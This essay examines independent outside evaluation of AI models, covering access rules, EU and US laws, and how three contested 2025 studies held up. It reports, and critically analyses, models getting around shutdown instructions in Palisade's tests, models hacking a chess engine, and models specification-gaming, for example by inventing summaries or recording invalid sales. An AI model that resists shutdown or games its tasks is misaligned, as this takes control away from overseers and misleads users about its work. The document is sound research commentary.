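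Universities and other trusted institutions could vet researchers in advance. Each institution would get its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to the institution that approved the user. This would take some decisions about access away from the developer and give institutions a reason to vet carefully. But developers could still exclude institutions that criticised them. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the institutions.

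Less dangerous research needs fewer checks. A team that measures how often a chatbot flatters its users can't help criminals much, so a developer would have little reason to suspend the team. For tests involving weapons or serious cyberattacks, a developer could reasonably insist on knowing who the researchers are and how they will store the results, but it can do this without controlling what they conclude.

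Some tests also put other people at risk. The Ad Observatory's extension raised a real privacy question for people who had not installed it, and an AI agent with internet access might damage systems outside the test. A developer that restricts a test for such reasons should name the risk and let the researcher propose a safer method. If it rejects every method that could produce an unfavourable result, its stated reason is much less believable.

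### Laws on outside evaluation

Voluntary promises protect researchers least when a finding is most damaging, because the developer then has the most reason to withdraw them. Laws can make it harder for a developer to refuse outside evaluation, but evaluators may still depend on the developer.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a partial safe harbor. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to appoint independent external evaluators to test models that could pose the most serious risks, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

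After release, the developer also has to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer selects the evaluators using criteria that it publishes. The evaluators still need another source of money for staff.

The code prohibits the developer from retaliating, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must protect users' data, avoid creating serious dangers and follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. They may choose whether to publish their findings. The developer may give the public only a summary of the risk report it sends to the EU's AI Office.

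Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The EU's AI Act still applies to Meta, but the company can propose other ways to comply.

Illinois goes further in one respect, because SB 315 will require large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. The auditors must be financially independent, but if the developer chooses and pays them, they may still want to keep its business. The public would also learn little from a critical audit if it saw only a certificate that the audit had taken place.

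California's SB 53 relies more on public documents. It also bans misleading statements about compliance, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars. Each developer writes its own safety framework, so it can choose modest commitments. But anyone can compare those commitments with the company's conduct without being selected or paid by the developer, as the Midas Project did.

Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors. Under the early 2025 version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits. Under the early version of AB 1405, AI auditors would register with the state so that the public could look them up and report misconduct. Registration would make it easier to identify a bad auditor, but would not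 by itself stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

None of these measures gives general protection to uninvited researchers. The EU's ban on retaliation covers evaluators the developer has accepted, and an audit law covers the auditor's work. A graduate student using an ordinary account might find a dangerous flaw that the official auditor missed, but the developer could still close the account for breaking its terms.

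## How well have unwelcome findings held up, and do readers trust them more?

Legal protection helps researchers publish, but their findings may still be wrong, and readers may not believe the correct ones. Three findings from 2025 have drawn enough criticism and follow-up work to show how well unwelcome research can hold up. Palisade Research found that some models prevented their own shutdown. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. A group of academics and employees of Cohere, an AI developer, accused a popular ranking site of favouring large developers.

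None of these studies depended on a developer's permission. Palisade and METR tested products that ordinary customers could use, though they could still have sent the companies a courtesy draft. The ranking site saw its critics' recommendations before the public did.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. It counted a model as resisting if the model got around the shutdown and answered more problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the fullest version of the study, which covered thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

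Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task, the rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when Palisade said the instruction took priority over all others.

The best-known objection came from Google DeepMind. Palisade had reported that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted, though less often than o3, so Google DeepMind had an interest in finding a harmless explanation. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, its researchers rebuilt the test from transcripts Palisade had released, then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

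| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means that a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after you have finished the problems | 100% |

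The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's rates, because the Google researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. But the rest of the table supports their explanation. The model had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it complied with the shutdown every time once it was clear which instruction mattered more. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

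Gemini's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. When it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, which suggests it did not always treat the threat as real.

Palisade published further tests while the Google researchers were still writing. It had also tried clearer instructions, but these did not completely stop the resistance. The Google researchers then tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test and found that it worked less well than their own. So both groups had reported their results correctly, and the results differed because they worded the instructions differently.

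The two sides also disagree less than the headlines suggested. Palisade set out to test whether models would resist shutdown to keep pursuing their goals, and its staff say they never claimed that models wanted to survive for survival's own sake. Google DeepMind agreed that the behaviour was a legitimate concern, because users cannot foresee every conflict between their instructions, but it considered the tests better evidence of accident risk than of models pursuing their own agenda.

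People still disagree about how much the behaviour reveals about future models. A reader of the Google post objected that a model had still worked out that staying on would help it finish a task, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step a model might find useful. One of the researchers replied that this reasoning concerned a single task, and that he no longer saw the case as evidence of a general drive towards self-preservation. The experiment cannot settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict that a model will comply if the instruction is clear enough.

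Thorstad adds that no model in the tests could have caused significant harm, that a single task is a poor basis for broad conclusions, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained when instructions were clear. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a forecast of catastrophe. But the observation has held up well, since researchers at a company with a motive to refute it reproduced the behaviour.

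### The chess study

In Palisade's other well-known study, o1 played against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Palisade reports that o1 tried to win by hacking, either changing the position on the board or disabling its opponent, and that o3 later did so to a greater extent. Palisade suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for achieving a result. A model trained this way might pursue the result in ways its users would not want.

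A chess game against a nearly unbeatable opponent is a narrow test of that idea. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) described the earlier chess work as a single toy setting and built eight settings of their own. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty, and the model could score well by inventing a summary. In another, a model short of its sales quota could meet it by recording an invalid sale.

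Every model they tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most and two Claude models least. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model cheated more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because before reinforcement learning some of the models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Telling models not to exploit the task reduced cheating but did not end it.

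These results support Palisade's explanation better than the chess games could, and they come from different authors, one of whom works at Google DeepMind. They do not confirm how often any model cheats at chess. GPT-5.6 Sol later cheated on METR's tests more than any earlier public model had, which suggests that the problem persisted beyond the models Palisade studied.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

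METR's result was unwelcome to companies that sell AI coding tools. It was also awkward for METR, which had recently published evidence that AI agents were improving quickly at software tasks.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

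Programmers in METR's study took 19% longer to finish tasks when METR let them use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The most obvious weakness was the small sample. The plausible slowdown ranged from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been very small. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The programmers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI tool to add. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including flaws in their own experiment. They found evidence that five had contributed, evidence against six and no clear answer on the rest. They warned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings or that later models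 would not help.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. In the first trial, the full group had taken 19% longer with AI. But both new estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect or a small slowdown.

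METR does not trust these figures much. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

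The missing people and tasks were probably the ones that AI helped most, so METR thinks the new estimates understate the benefit. It concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The original trial is therefore still credible as a measurement of those 16 people in early 2025, but it is a poor guide to how AI tools affect programmers now.

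### How METR chose its headline

In 2025, METR had to decide how prominently to report a result that it expected people to misunderstand. METR (2025) explains in its notes on scientific communication that hurried readers would draw the wrong conclusion from data published without interpretation, but that emphasising only the lesson it considered most important might impose its own mistaken beliefs on them.

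METR considered leading with the programmers' overestimate of AI's benefits, which was statistically stronger than the finding that AI slowed them down and more likely to apply elsewhere. It decided against this because it was confident the slowdown was real for the people it had studied. It also recognised that if it was wrong about how fast AI was improving, playing down the slowdown would hide evidence of that. It put the slowdown in the title of its main chart and added the programmers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of people and tasks.

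An earlier mistake had influenced this choice. METR had published a chart showing that AI agents could complete longer and longer tasks, and many people thought it covered all kinds of work. The data covered only software tasks that a computer could mark automatically. METR had explained this in the paper but wished it had been clearer in the blog post.

METR says it prioritises accuracy over reach, even when this reduces its influence. Its public doubts about its second experiment are consistent with that policy.

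### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. It uses the votes to rank models. Developers care about the ranking because journalists, customers and academics use it to compare models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that a few developers had privately tested many versions of a model and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the contest data, which they could use to tailor their models to the site. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 models almost entirely, though it listed only 47 as retired.

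Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the site. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. Cohere had a commercial motive to find unfair treatment, but it also had information that most academics lack, including nearly 200,000 conversations the site had sent to its models.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's claims. Some disputes are partly about definitions or which test a number came from.

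| Claim by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy let selected developers test many versions in private | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could do so | LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, so the old wording was evidently unclear |
| Choosing the best of several versions could add about 100 points | This came from a simulation with arbitrary settings; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades | The existence of an advantage is clearer than its size |
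| Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data | Open models made up 40.9% | Singh and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights separately; including them gives 38.6% |
| Training on the site's data could improve performance by up to 112% | The test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, not visitors' votes | LMArena is right about the test, which the paper also names |

The argument over private testing is the most important. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena without disclosing that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that each score was uncertain by about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. That is correct, but a developer that is allowed to publish only the higher score can benefit from such chance differences.

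LMArena's better answer is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score gradually disappears. Continued voting does not remove the advantage of testing versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model that had performed similarly on the company's own tests, and these scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena sees testing several versions as a service that helps developers find their best model, but Singh and colleagues worry that developers will instead find the version that best suits the site's visitors. When they trained a model mostly on the site's data in a separate experiment, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly.

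The paper mistakenly gives two inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. They cannot both be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions should increase the gain. An accuracy check might have caught this, although a full preview would have revealed the secret test with identical copies. The authors had raised the uneven treatment with the site in November 2024 and shared their recommendations before publication.

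LMArena said it was discussing corrections with the authors and announced several changes. It would mark retired models clearly, and it would label scores provisional until the models had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. The label falls well short of the authors' main demand, that the site publish every score, including those of private versions. The criticism led a reluctant organisation to promise improvements, but the size of the distortion remained in dispute.

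### What replaced the developer's check

Without an accuracy check by the developer, these groups relied on open records and on criticism after publication.

Palisade tries to make its data hard to dispute. Volkov (2025) explains in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* that the group records every exchange with a model through an outside provider, so its staff cannot alter the records later. It stores all the data for a study together and excludes anything outside that store from the paper. Software builds the charts and the paper directly from the data, so staff can trace a percentage in a chart back to the individual judgements and model outputs behind it.

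Volkov says that a critic once used a widely read thread to accuse Palisade of making extraordinary claims, then retracted the accusation after seeing the data. This is Palisade's own account, but complete records do protect a group from the charge that it made something up or published only its most alarming transcripts.

Complete records do not guarantee a correct interpretation. Palisade's transcripts were genuine, but the Google researchers used them to build a strong case for another explanation. Palisade's code was not yet available, so they could do this only because Palisade had published the transcripts. The test was also simple enough for people outside the large companies to attempt. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, set out to reproduce the test from start to finish.

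METR's open data has also let outsiders look for patterns that an average can hide. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks for which programmers had expected AI to save substantial time. TFD published the analysis less than three weeks after METR's update and later corrected a calculation in it.

Chatbot Arena was harder to check. LMArena had published some of its data, but not the private scores that would have shown how much each developer gained, so Singh and colleagues had to use simulations and Cohere's own submissions instead.

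### Peer review

Academic journals and conferences ask other experts to review papers before publication, but many AI safety groups skip this step. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow when models change so quickly. According to the academic David Krueger, researchers also say that they already work with the people they want to reach, don't know how to write academic papers, or are too busy.

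Peer review in machine learning also has serious problems. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to review papers, a practice that ICML, a leading conference, has condemned. Forums such as LessWrong can provide detailed criticism much sooner than peer review, and the Google researchers' objection to Palisade's study appeared there.

But people on a forum choose what to read, and many of them share the same friends, funders and beliefs. Transformer cites researchers who compared studies of scheming in AI models with twentieth-century attempts to teach apes language. They warned that people who expect to find a behaviour may interpret ambiguous evidence too generously, especially in a small community whose members often write papers together. Outside reviewers would be more likely to question that community's assumptions. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also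 funds much of the field, so Transformer's criticism of the field is unlikely to be self-serving.

The Leaderboard Illusion shows that peer review can follow public debate. Nobody had formally reviewed the paper when Sara Hooker, one of its authors, discussed it with BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, in 2025. Singh and colleagues later presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference that normally reviews papers before accepting them. By then LMArena had published its objections, and people using its ranking had been able to learn about the private tests months earlier.

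### Can critics guess Palisade's results from its views?

Some critics of Palisade say that anyone who knows the group's opinions can roughly guess its results, because it looks for evidence that supports its opinions. Open data and peer review don't fully address this complaint. Almost everything Palisade published before 2025 warned of a danger, such as software that manipulates people online or criminals retraining downloadable models.

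Palisade Research does not claim to be neutral about AI policy. In an appeal for donations, it said it had about seven months of funding left and listed news coverage and citations in Congress among its achievements. A study that found models harmless would probably have attracted less coverage and fewer citations.

Palisade's staff reply that researchers can expect a result without deciding it in advance. They compare themselves to scientists who suspect that cigarettes cause cancer and want to prove it. Good scientists in that position still report negative results and avoid exaggeration. The staff say they could not predict which models would cheat at chess, and that they would publish a surprising result even if it weakened their political case. They also say they do not believe current models are dangerous in the ways that worry them most.

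One staff member conceded part of the criticism, saying that what to investigate matters at least as much as what to publish. Palisade looks for behaviour that is relevant to its argument about catastrophic risk and will make an impression on non-experts. The shutdown study grew out of a request for demonstrations that models with different goals would all seek things like their own survival. The staff member thinks the study did not really demonstrate this, but Palisade published it because the result was interesting.

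This is a reasonable defence of Palisade's honesty, but the critics are right that readers cannot generalise far from its findings. If a group searches for alarming behaviour and finds it, readers learn that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is or how many other tests found nothing. Staff say the shutdown result appeared in about the second set-up they tried, which would make a long search unlikely, but outsiders cannot easily confirm their account.

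Palisade accepts that research like its own mostly produces "existence proofs", and it plans to vary its instructions and settings more systematically. Studies such as that of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues help because testing eight settings gives better evidence of a general tendency than testing one. But they chose settings that gave models a chance to cheat, so their rates do not show how often models cheat in everyday use. A group could go further by asking a sceptic to choose some of the tests before anyone has seen the results.

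Developers are also selective about the findings they publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Readers who discount Palisade's work because of its views should therefore similarly discount reassuring research from a company that sells the models.

### Independence, accuracy and belief

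An independent finding is easier to trust, but not necessarily correct. The Google researchers found a real weakness in Palisade's experiment, even though their employer's own model was under criticism. Cohere's staff identified rules that the ranking site agreed to clarify, even though they had a commercial interest in attacking it. METR had no product to sell, but its estimate went out of date within a year.

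There is good evidence that expert readers care who paid for research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied each trial's quality and stated funding source. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe drugs from company-funded trials as drugs from trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They could tell strong trials from weak ones, but they rated company-funded trials lower at every level of quality.

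Doctors have reason to discount company-sponsored medical studies somewhat, since these do reach favourable conclusions more often. But doctors who discount even rigorous trials may ignore good evidence. Similarly, a sound AI safety test might not persuade people if the developer paid for it. The experiment concerned funding, though, not whether a company had read the report first. A reader might trust METR's review of an Anthropic document because METR took no payment, without knowing or caring what Anthropic could redact.

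There is much less evidence about public trust in AI safety researchers. Transformer cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public interest. Transformer argues that scientists earn some of this trust through peer review, formal qualifications and years of training, which many AI safety groups do without. It is unclear whether the public would trust these groups as much, because some of their staff do not call themselves scientists.

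News coverage and political attention show that an independent group can reach a large audience, but not that the audience understood the result. US Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade at a hearing and said that AI had sometimes chosen "to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote its code. The shutdown tests can't support a claim that strong, because the goal the models pursued, finishing maths problems, came from their users. Palisade quoted Perry's remark in its appeal for donations.

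Readers may also keep believing a finding after its authors have updated it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, appeared in August, six months after METR's second set of results. It described METR's estimate for the original programmers as "essentially unchanged", although the estimate had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. In October, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeated the main findings of The Leaderboard Illusion as evidence against ranking models by popular vote, and its discussion of the ranking did not mention LMArena's reply.
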